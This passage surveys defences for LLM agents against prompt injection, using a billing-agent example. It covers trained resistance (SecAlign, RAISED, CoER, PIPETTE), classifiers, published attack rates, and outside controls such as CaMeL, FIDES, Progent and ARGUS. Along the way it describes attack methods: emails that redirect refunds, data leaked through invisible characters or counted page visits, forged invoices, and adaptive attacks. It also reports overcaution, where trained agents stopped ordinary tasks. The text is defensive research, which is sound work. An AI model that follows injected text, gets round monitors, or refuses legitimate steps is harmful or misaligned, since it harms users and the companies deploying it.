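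Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's come first, then the user's, then any text that arrives through a tool. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. If the company tells the billing agent to charge only open invoices, the agent should ignore an email that tells it to charge anything else.

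The ranking helps less when an email breaks no explicit rule. Maria's request to pay her invoice arrives through a tool, so it has the lowest rank, but the agent's job is to act on it.

### Training on attacked examples

StruQ (2024) puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model on examples whose data contains an injected instruction. The model learns to give the response that would have been right without the injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the objective for an agent as

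*L* = −Σ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

where *H*′ₜ is the context at step *t* with the injection in it, *a*ₜ is the action from a run without the injection, and *π* is the probability that the model gives to that action. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to act as if the injection were absent.

SecAlign (2025) also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has three parts:

- a context *x* that contains a user's task and an injected instruction
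- a preferred response *y*⁺ that carries out the user's task
- a rejected response *y*⁻ that carries out the injected instruction

For the billing agent, *x* might contain Maria's request along with an order to refund a stranger. *y*⁺ would charge her for invoice 4417, and *y*⁻ would issue the refund. SecAlign trains on such examples with a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

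*L* = −log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here *π*₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. At the start, *π* and *π*₀ are equal and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of *y*⁺ and halves that of *y*⁻, the loss falls to 0.22. Training therefore shifts the model towards the user's task and away from the injected one.

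Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that both kinds of training can make an agent worse at ordinary work. In one of their tests, a user asked an agent to change a password on its own. The original model used its tools to fetch a verification code and finished the job. The trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

This is probably because many more training examples teach the model to ignore directions in a tool's output than to follow them. The billing agent could develop the same habit. If the accounts system replied that invoice 4418 had replaced 4417, the agent might stop instead of looking up the new invoice.

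### Learning from the model's own undisturbed behaviour

RAISED tries to avoid this problem by using the model's own normal behaviour as the target. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents a small simulated environment with tools, a user's request, and code that checks whether a run succeeded. The prompts favour tasks in which the agent has to follow legitimate guidance from a tool.
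2. The same copy attempts the task, which gives a record of how it behaves when nobody attacks it.
3. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.
4. A second copy, the student, trains on these runs both with and without the injections.

The student minimises

*L* = Σᵢ *D*_KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*′ᵢ) )

where *q*ᵢ gives the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token at position *i*, and *p* gives the student's. The text before that position, *h*′ᵢ, may or may not contain an injection, but *q*ᵢ always comes from the clean version. *D*_KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to behave as though the injection were missing while still using the rest of the tool's output.

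The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which outside text can contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. SecAlign++ is a later version of SecAlign, and PromptGuard 2 is a separate classifier.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
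|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Training worked far better than changing the prompt. Spotlighting and sandwiching made little difference to attack success, and sandwiching lowered Gemma's score on a separate test of ordinary tool use from 57% to 33%. RAISED and SecAlign++ provided about equal resistance, but SecAlign++ reduced usefulness on AgentDyn by 16 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for RAISED.

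RAISED also worked on two other models. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 11.7% to 0.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. SecAlign++ cut it to 4.0% for Nemotron. Neither training method made Nemotron less useful on AgentDojo, so how much SecAlign++ reduces usefulness depends on the model.

Dhouib and colleagues tested whether the objective itself mattered by training Gemma with three objectives on the same data and comparing its answers to 500 ordinary questions with those of the original model. The other two objectives changed the model's probabilities at least 29 times as much as RAISED did. This is consistent with RAISED's smaller loss of usefulness, but it doesn't prove that the change in probabilities causes the loss.

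For the comparison with SecAlign++, the researchers stopped its training early to limit the loss of usefulness. Longer training would have lowered attack success further but reduced usefulness more. A more serious limitation is that all the attacks were static, meaning their wording did not depend on the model under test.

### Separate classifiers

A classifier such as PromptGuard 2 reads incoming text and flags likely injections before they reach the agent. A company can add one without retraining its main model, which is useful when another company owns that model. In the Gemma tests, the classifier barely reduced the agent's performance when there was no attack.

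During attacks, however, PromptGuard 2 lowered Gemma's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 64.0% to 42.9%. Text that contains an attack often also contains information the agent needs, and a filter that discards the whole text removes that information too. If a message Maria forwarded with her payment request contained a hostile line, the filter might stop the attack but also prevent the agent from paying her invoice.

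Classifiers also miss attacks that don't resemble the ones they were trained on. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter because its instructions seemed to address the employee. A stricter filter would catch more of these attacks, but it would also reject more legitimate emails, since customers write to the billing agent to ask it to do things.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

A defence may have a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks only because it recognises their style. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the hostile request looked like part of the normal work. They did not change the attacker's goal, the place where the text appeared or the tool the attacker wanted the agent to use.

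Changing the wording of the attacks raised the number that succeeded from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained with the SecAlign approach. Against two guard models, the number rose from 7 to 16 for PIGuard and from 4 to 26 for TSGuard, which left TSGuard barely better than no defence. Meta-SecAlign still allowed the fewest successful attacks, but more than three times as many as before.

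The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Without any defence, Gemma obeyed 1.0% of the basic attacks in InjecAgent, 39.5% in AgentDojo and 53.4% in AgentDyn. A company that tested Gemma only on InjecAgent might have concluded that it needed no defence.

A better test uses adaptive attacks, which people or programs design with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used them to break twelve published defences, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

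An "adaptive" attacker can mean one who knows how the defence works or one who revises an attack after seeing how the agent responds. He and colleagues give these two meanings separate names because a test can include one without the other. For example, someone who emails the billing agent may know nothing about its training but can still read its replies and try again.

### Training against a changing attacker

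If attackers adapt, developers can train the agent against an attacker that adapts too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B. Their attacker is a language model that can place text in several tool results during one run and can see how the agent responded to its earlier attempts. Training has three stages:

1. The attacker learns from successful attacks that stronger models carried out on the untrained agent.
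2. The attacker and the agent train against each other by reinforcement learning, in which each model gets a numerical reward for the outcome of a run. Each also faces older versions of its opponent, so that the agent keeps its resistance to earlier attacks.
3. The trained attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 runs that completed the task without a successful attack.

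In the second stage, the agent's reward is

- 1 if it completes the task and the attack fails
- −0.2 if it doesn't complete the task and the attack fails
- −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task

The small penalty for an unfinished task discourages the agent from giving up whenever something looks suspicious. The rewards also determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent must either act on an email or stop, and acting leads to a successful attack with probability *p* and otherwise completes the task. Acting has an expected reward of 1 − 2*p*, which is better than the −0.2 for stopping whenever *p* is below 60%. For an agent that charges cards, the company would want a much larger penalty for a successful attack.

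The table gives averages over three rounds of testing, each with 1,187 adaptive cases. In a safe completion, the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Safe completions under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained only on fixed attacks | 75.6% | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
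| After the second stage | 79.2% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After the third stage | 80.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The second row shows that a fixed test can overstate how well a defence works. Training on fixed attacks cut successful attacks by more than half in the fixed test but by only a quarter in the adaptive one. The gap was wider with a different reinforcement learning method. After that training, fixed attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 39.8% of the time, almost as often as before training.

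Most of the improvement came in the third stage, when the agent imitated stronger models, but the contest in the second stage also seemed to help. When Zhang and colleagues held the teachers and the amount of training data fixed, the agent did best if it had been through the second stage and the examples came from runs against the trained attackers.

The 0.2% amounts to two or three successful attacks per round, a very good result for a small model. But the test attacker could only revise its text within a run. It did not train against the finished agent, as a determined attacker with enough access could. The result is strong evidence that the agent resists a capable attacker that has not specialised in it.

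### When a larger collection of attacks helps less

Developers often run an automated tool to find attacks, then train the agent on every attack that worked. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the tool that finds more attacks also produces the safer agent. They compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested the copies with three kinds of attack that neither tool had supplied. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful kind of attack hijacked.

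| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of clean runs | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of clean runs | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the results reflect known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

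The "three of four" result is weaker evidence than it appears. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671), so those two rows barely test the effect of size. The two Qwen rows do test it, but their results are opposite. Only the gap of eight tasks is large, and with 40 tasks it could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that the size of an attack collection is a poor guide to the protection it gives. It doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent worse, because the two tools it compares differ in more than the number of attacks they find. It also doesn't show that either collection left Qwen3-4B easier to hijack than it was before training.

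He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep repeating a few techniques in new words. They sorted the attacks by technique and had an LLM rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the known techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early on. The researchers then gave their own tool an additional reward,

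*r* = *s* · (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and *E* is how well the techniques found so far explain it. A successful attack with a new technique earns almost 1, while a reworded old one earns almost nothing. This tool reached a score of about 0.60.

The full method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. An attacker that revised its text about 250 times per task then succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks against each of three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, up from 62% before training.

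The older training methods often made agents safer partly by making them less useful. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate clean runs, attackers hijacked few tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%.

### The rates that AI companies publish

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The rates vary so much with the conditions that a single number can mislead. VentureBeat gives these results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026:

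| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

All four rows describe the same model. An attacker with 200 attempts at the graphical interface would usually succeed even with the safeguards on, although someone who knew only the coding result would think the model was immune.

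Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding had a 0.41% success rate against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. The risk implied by these figures depends on whether they count attempts or scenarios. An attack that succeeds on 0.41% of independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200.

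OpenAI's figures are averages over its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, but the billing agent mainly faces indirect ones.

The 0.05% figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find them. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models to resist them. A model trained on one attacker's methods may resist that attacker better than it resists attackers that use different methods.

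According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect attacks and 99.99% robust to direct ones. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate is an improvement only if OpenAI used equally hard attacks both times.

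It is reasonable to compare the three GPT-5.6 models with each other, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 in coding, and Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards. But OpenAI's averages aren't comparable with Anthropic's rates for a particular setting, nor are results for one attempt comparable with results for 200. Fable 5's 0.41% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.9% therefore don't show which model would be safer for the billing agent.

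Even the ranking of one company's models can depend on the test. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models.

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) date from November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 system card. The older rates are a guide to how such tests behave, but they shouldn't be taken as the rates for the newer models.

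### How far a company can rely on trained resistance

The best argument for trained resistance is that it covers requests nobody foresaw. Systems such as CaMeL and Progent enforce rules outside the model, but somebody has to decide what those rules allow. A rule that a charge must match an open invoice is easy to write. It is much harder to write a rule for which facts belong in a reply to an unusual complaint, and there the agent's own judgement may be the only protection.

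Because trained resistance is part of the model, a company also benefits from it in every harness without writing any policy. The results for RAISED, CoER and PIPETTE suggest that this training no longer has to make a model much less useful. On this evidence, a company choosing between a trained and an untrained model of equal ability should take the trained one.

The argument against relying on training is that it makes hostile text less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. An idempotency key prevents a second charge whatever the model writes, as long as the payment service honours it. A trained model offers no similar guarantee, because its resistance is measured as an average over the attacks that somebody thought to test. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as one layer of defence, not as a substitute for access control or sandboxing.

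Companies often accept imperfect protection, as banks do when they tolerate some fraud, and this is reasonable when each successful attack does limited harm. If one hostile email in 200 makes the billing agent send a confused answer, the company can apologise. But if one in 200 gets a refund sent to the attacker's card, the attacker can profit by sending 200 emails, so the company needs a limit on refunds that holds even when an email has fooled the model.

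## Limiting what a misled agent can do

If a limit on refunds has to hold even when an email has fooled the model, it can't depend on the model's judgement. The company can enforce the limit in ordinary software between the model and its tools. If that software refuses every refund to a card that didn't make the original payment, an attacker who fools the model still can't get the money.

An attacker who keeps trying may get past a trained model, but repetition doesn't help against a rule in ordinary software. The attacker can still get whatever the rule allows, so the hard part for the company becomes writing the right rule.

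### Permissions, monitors and labels

Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its job requires. For example, a billing agent needs to charge stored cards, but it doesn't need a tool for changing a customer's email address. Permissions can also be narrowed for each task. While the agent handles a message from one customer, it needs access only to that customer's invoices and card.

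A reference monitor is a program outside the model that enforces such limits by checking every action against a policy before the action runs. James Anderson set out three requirements for one in 1972: every action must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. The company would break the first requirement if it checked calls to the charging tool but let the agent run commands that reach the payment service directly.

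A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It matters most for agents that run code, because it can keep a misled agent from deleting a company's database. But Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, an attacker can still trick the agent into emailing private data.

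Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence or where it may go. Integrity labels record how much to trust the source, and confidentiality labels record who may read the data. An integrity rule could stop a stranger's email from affecting whose card the agent charges. A confidentiality rule could stop the agent from sending Maria's invoice to anyone but her.

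### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | In the billing company |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The model matches an email to "send a payment link" |
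| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | An email can't add a refund to the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile email affects only the answer about that email |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and only the second reads untrusted text | The model with tools passes on an invoice number without seeing it |
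| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The program, once written, decides which steps can happen |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes text that later steps don't need | The email is gone before the model writes the reply |

These designs make an agent safer by making it less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. The billing agent would lose little because it follows almost the same steps for every payment request, but an agent that investigates disputes would lose more because it has to choose each step based on what it has just read.

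In a commentary on the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) advises developers to assume that anyone who gets text into a model controls everything the model does next. Even a short answer from a model without tools could then carry an attack. The paper suggests letting such a model pass names of up to 30 characters to a coding agent, but Willison wonders whether a name like "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance" could get the agent to delete files. A whole number or a yes-or-no answer leaves much less room for such instructions.

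### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, the system behind the code-then-execute pattern, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in March 2025. It builds on the dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model writes a program from the trusted request, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

For the billing agent, the trusted request is the company's standing instruction to handle payment emails. Maria's own email counts as untrusted, because anyone can send one. A simplified program might look like this:

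```
email   = read_email(latest)
number  = ask_quarantined("Which invoice does the sender want to pay?",
                          email.body, answer=whole_number)
invoice = look_up_invoice(number)
if invoice.is_open:
    receipt = charge_card(invoice.customer, invoice.amount)
    send_confirmation(email.sender, invoice.amount, receipt)
```

CaMeL would then handle Maria's request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the company's instruction and the list of tools. It never sees the email.
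2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to answer with a whole number and returns 4417.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. It passes the labels on to anything it computes from that value. The 180 dollars, for example, came from the accounts system, after a lookup that used a number from an email.
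4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. For a charge, the policy might require that the amount came from the accounts system and that the invoice belongs to the sender. For a confirmation, it might require that the recipient may read everything in the message.

Banning all calls that depend on untrusted data would block every charge, since each one starts with a number from an email. The company needs a more specific policy like this one.

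Suppose an attacker emails the agent to get Maria's billing details. The hostile passage may completely mislead the quarantined model, but the model can do no more than return the number 4417. The program looks up Maria's invoice and tries to charge her card. The interpreter blocks the charge because the invoice doesn't belong to the sender. It would also block the confirmation, because the attacker isn't allowed to read Maria's data. This protection requires the mail system to verify the sender's address. If the attacker could forge Maria's address, the charge would go through.

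*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, which may come from an earlier version of the paper.

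The threat model assumes that the original request is honest, and it leaves out some indirect leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so that anyone with the server's logs can learn the number by counting the visits. The billing agent could leak in a similar way. If it replied differently to requests for paid and open invoices, a stranger could find out which invoices were still open. The company could prevent this by sending the same reply whenever the sender doesn't match the invoice.

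### FIDES and Progent

In CaMeL, the model writes its whole program before it reads any untrusted data. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose its steps as it goes. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and

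readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

An agent that combined Maria's invoice with another customer's could therefore send the result to neither of them.

In a simple version of this scheme, any email that entered the billing agent's context would make the context untrusted, and the policy would then block every charge. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data in variables, and the main model receives only the variables' names. It can query a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the answer to yes or no. The policy can let such an answer influence a charge, because it is too short to carry an attacker's instructions.

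In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's counts by hand, for example where it had scored a blocked call as a success. They also left out attacks that only changed the wording of a message the policy allowed, so the zero doesn't cover them. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company using FIDES would have to work out which fields an attacker can reach.

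With its policies on, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent without any, averaging 50% compared with 84% across the four test environments. A basic agent under the same kind of policies completed 42%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With the policies off, FIDES trailed the basic agent by 24 percentage points using GPT-4o but by only 6 using the reasoning model o1, so the loss would probably be smaller with newer models.

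Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take a simpler approach. Progent doesn't track where data came from. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Some proposals may come from an LLM that a hostile email has fooled, so Progent compares the old policy *P* with the new one *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if

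*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, compares the old and new policies. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, the change needs approval.

Suppose the billing agent starts with a rule that allows charges up to 500 dollars. After the accounts system returns Maria's invoice, the LLM proposes allowing only a charge of 180 dollars to her card. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change. If a hostile email then leads the LLM to propose access to a refund tool, Progent requires approval first.

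With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The researchers had every policy expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so these results don't rely on the approval step. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when Progent kept its first policy throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

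| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The source and readers of each value in a program | The source and readers of data in the context and in tool calls | The name and arguments of each tool call |
| When the model chooses its steps | Before it reads untrusted data | During the run | During the run |
| Who writes the policy | People | People | An LLM, with optional fixed rules from people |
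| What it takes to adopt | A rewritten agent | A new planner | A check in front of the tools |

Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent, but it can't distinguish an amount that came from the accounts system from the same amount in a stranger's email. If the rule allows any charge up to 500 dollars, an attacker can still use an email to choose which charge the agent makes. The published results don't show which system is safest, because the researchers used different models and counted successful attacks differently.

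### Independent tests of outside limits

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, which made several trained defences look much stronger than they were. However, Shi and colleagues also attacked Progent adaptively, for example by telling the policy-writing LLM to allow every tool, and attack success rose only slightly.

Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test of Progent in June 2026. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the ordinary ones, although the difference could also be chance. It used a single template, and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The researchers say the result is consistent with outside limits being harder to beat than detectors, but not proof of it.

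*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on 13 tasks, with 156 attacks on each combination of defence and model. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% |
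| Stricter checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |
| Marked text and an LLM detector, with no monitor | 10% | 0% |

The strictest monitor worked even though the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs with it in place. All 14 attacks that got past it belonged to one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The researchers had predicted that this task would remain vulnerable, and being able to predict such gaps is an advantage of a monitor over a detector. But the monitor's permissions matched the study's own definition of an authorised action, so the low rate of successful attacks is partly a result of the study's design.

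On the larger model, the detector did better than any monitor. The attacks were fixed, however, and none of them aimed at the detector.

The researchers also collected 33 ways to write a harmful call, such as hiding an extra address in a list of recipients. The simple argument checks would have let 18 through, the stricter ones 6, and the task-based permissions 1. The simple and stricter checks scored about the same in the table because the attacks tested there didn't use such tricks.

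The strictest monitor also helped when nobody was attacking. Without it, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary runs. Adding the monitor raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50% to 71%. A limit on the billing agent's charges would likewise stop a wrong charge, whether caused by an attacker or by the model's own mistake.

### Harm within the rules

An attacker who can't add an action may still be able to change one the policy allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an email assistant that sets its plan before it reads anything. A hostile email can't make it send a second message, but it can change the reply the assistant was going to send anyway. The assistant might hide private data in the reply using invisible characters. Quarantining the model that drafts the reply doesn't solve this, because that model reads the hostile text.

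CaMeL leaves a similar gap in the billing agent. Suppose Maria has two open invoices, 4417 and 4471, and her email quotes someone else's message, which contains a hostile instruction. That instruction could cause the quarantined model to return 4471 when she asked to pay 4417. Both invoices are hers and the amounts come from the accounts system, so the charge passes every check. The harm is small because the policy limits the charge to a bill Maria owes.

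The usual response is to tighten the policy until the remaining harm is acceptable. FIDES can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision to act. The billing company could also replace model-written confirmations with a fixed template that takes the amount from the accounts system and the receipt number from the payment service, which leaves an attacker nothing to rewrite. This wouldn't work for an unusual complaint, because a model has to read it and write the reply.

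### Tasks that depend on a document

An agent is harder to protect when the user doesn't tell it exactly what to do. To pay the latest electricity bill, for example, the agent has to take the amount and the account from the bill. If the user asks it to do what Alice wants in her email, even the choice of tool depends on the email, so a defence that treats the email only as data prevents the agent from doing the task.

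Costa and colleagues found that about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks require the agent to look at data before it can choose its steps. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. When the file is a bill to be paid, FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read it, as the policy is designed to do, and the bill stays unpaid.

One solution is to turn the open question into a multiple-choice one. The quarantined model could sort each customer's email into payment, dispute or change of address, and the company could write a safe procedure for each category. This works as long as the company can list the types of request in advance.

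Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, try to handle requests that nobody listed. ARGUS lets documents guide an agent's actions, but it checks what evidence supports each action:

1. An LLM derives three conditions from the user's request, which every later action has to respect.
2. As the agent works, ARGUS records which text led to which action and which action produced which new text.
3. When the agent reads something new, an LLM divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports.
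4. Before any action with a side effect, an LLM traces each argument back to the passages it came from.
5. If an argument depends on an anomalous passage, an LLM checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value. Another check compares the action with the conditions from the first step. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint.

Suppose the electricity bill contains a hidden note that asks for a second payment of the same amount to another account, as a service charge. ARGUS would allow the payment for the bill but block the second one, because only the note supports it.

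Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks written to blend in with their surroundings. GPT-4o-mini ran both the agent and the checks.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

The tool filter allows only the tools that the user's request seems to need. It can't stop an attacker who misuses one of those tools, such as the payment tool in a payment task. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as signs of an attack. ARGUS blocked slightly fewer attacks than MELON but interfered much less with ordinary work, and used only 24% more tokens than the undefended agent. The comparison didn't include CaMeL, FIDES or Progent.

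ARGUS usually prevented the harmful action, but the agent still completed only about a third of its tasks under attack (last column). An attacker who only wanted to stop customers from paying their bills could often succeed.

The people who wrote the attacks then revised them with full knowledge of how ARGUS works, including why it had blocked each one. Attack success rose to 5.9% overall, and from 2.5% to 15.0% for attacks hidden in messages between agents. The researchers tested only one final version of each revised attack, so a patient attacker would probably succeed more often. ARGUS also relies on LLMs for its checks, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

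One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice. The attacker's account was the only one in the evidence, so everything ARGUS checked was consistent. The billing agent would have the same problem if someone planted a false invoice in the accounts system. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparison with other records.

### Writing the right policy

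A monitor enforces its policy even when the policy is bad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete, and people can easily get them wrong. It also warns that hostile text might cause an automatic update to loosen the rules. Progent's solver detects every loosening, but it can't determine whether the change is legitimate, so someone still has to judge that.

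A misled agent can do more harm when the monitor's policy is missing rules. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model and rated the worst action in each run from 0 to 10 for harm. The average was 0.69 with a complete policy, 1.62 with a fifth of the rules missing, and 3.21 with two fifths missing. The exact values depend on their invented tasks, but the increase shows why a monitor should block any action its policy doesn't mention, as Progent does.

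Labels can also be missing or wrong. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data without a label as trusted, so one forgotten label can expose the agent to attack. If a customer's text is hostile, a clerk who pastes it into a request to the agent would also make it look trusted.

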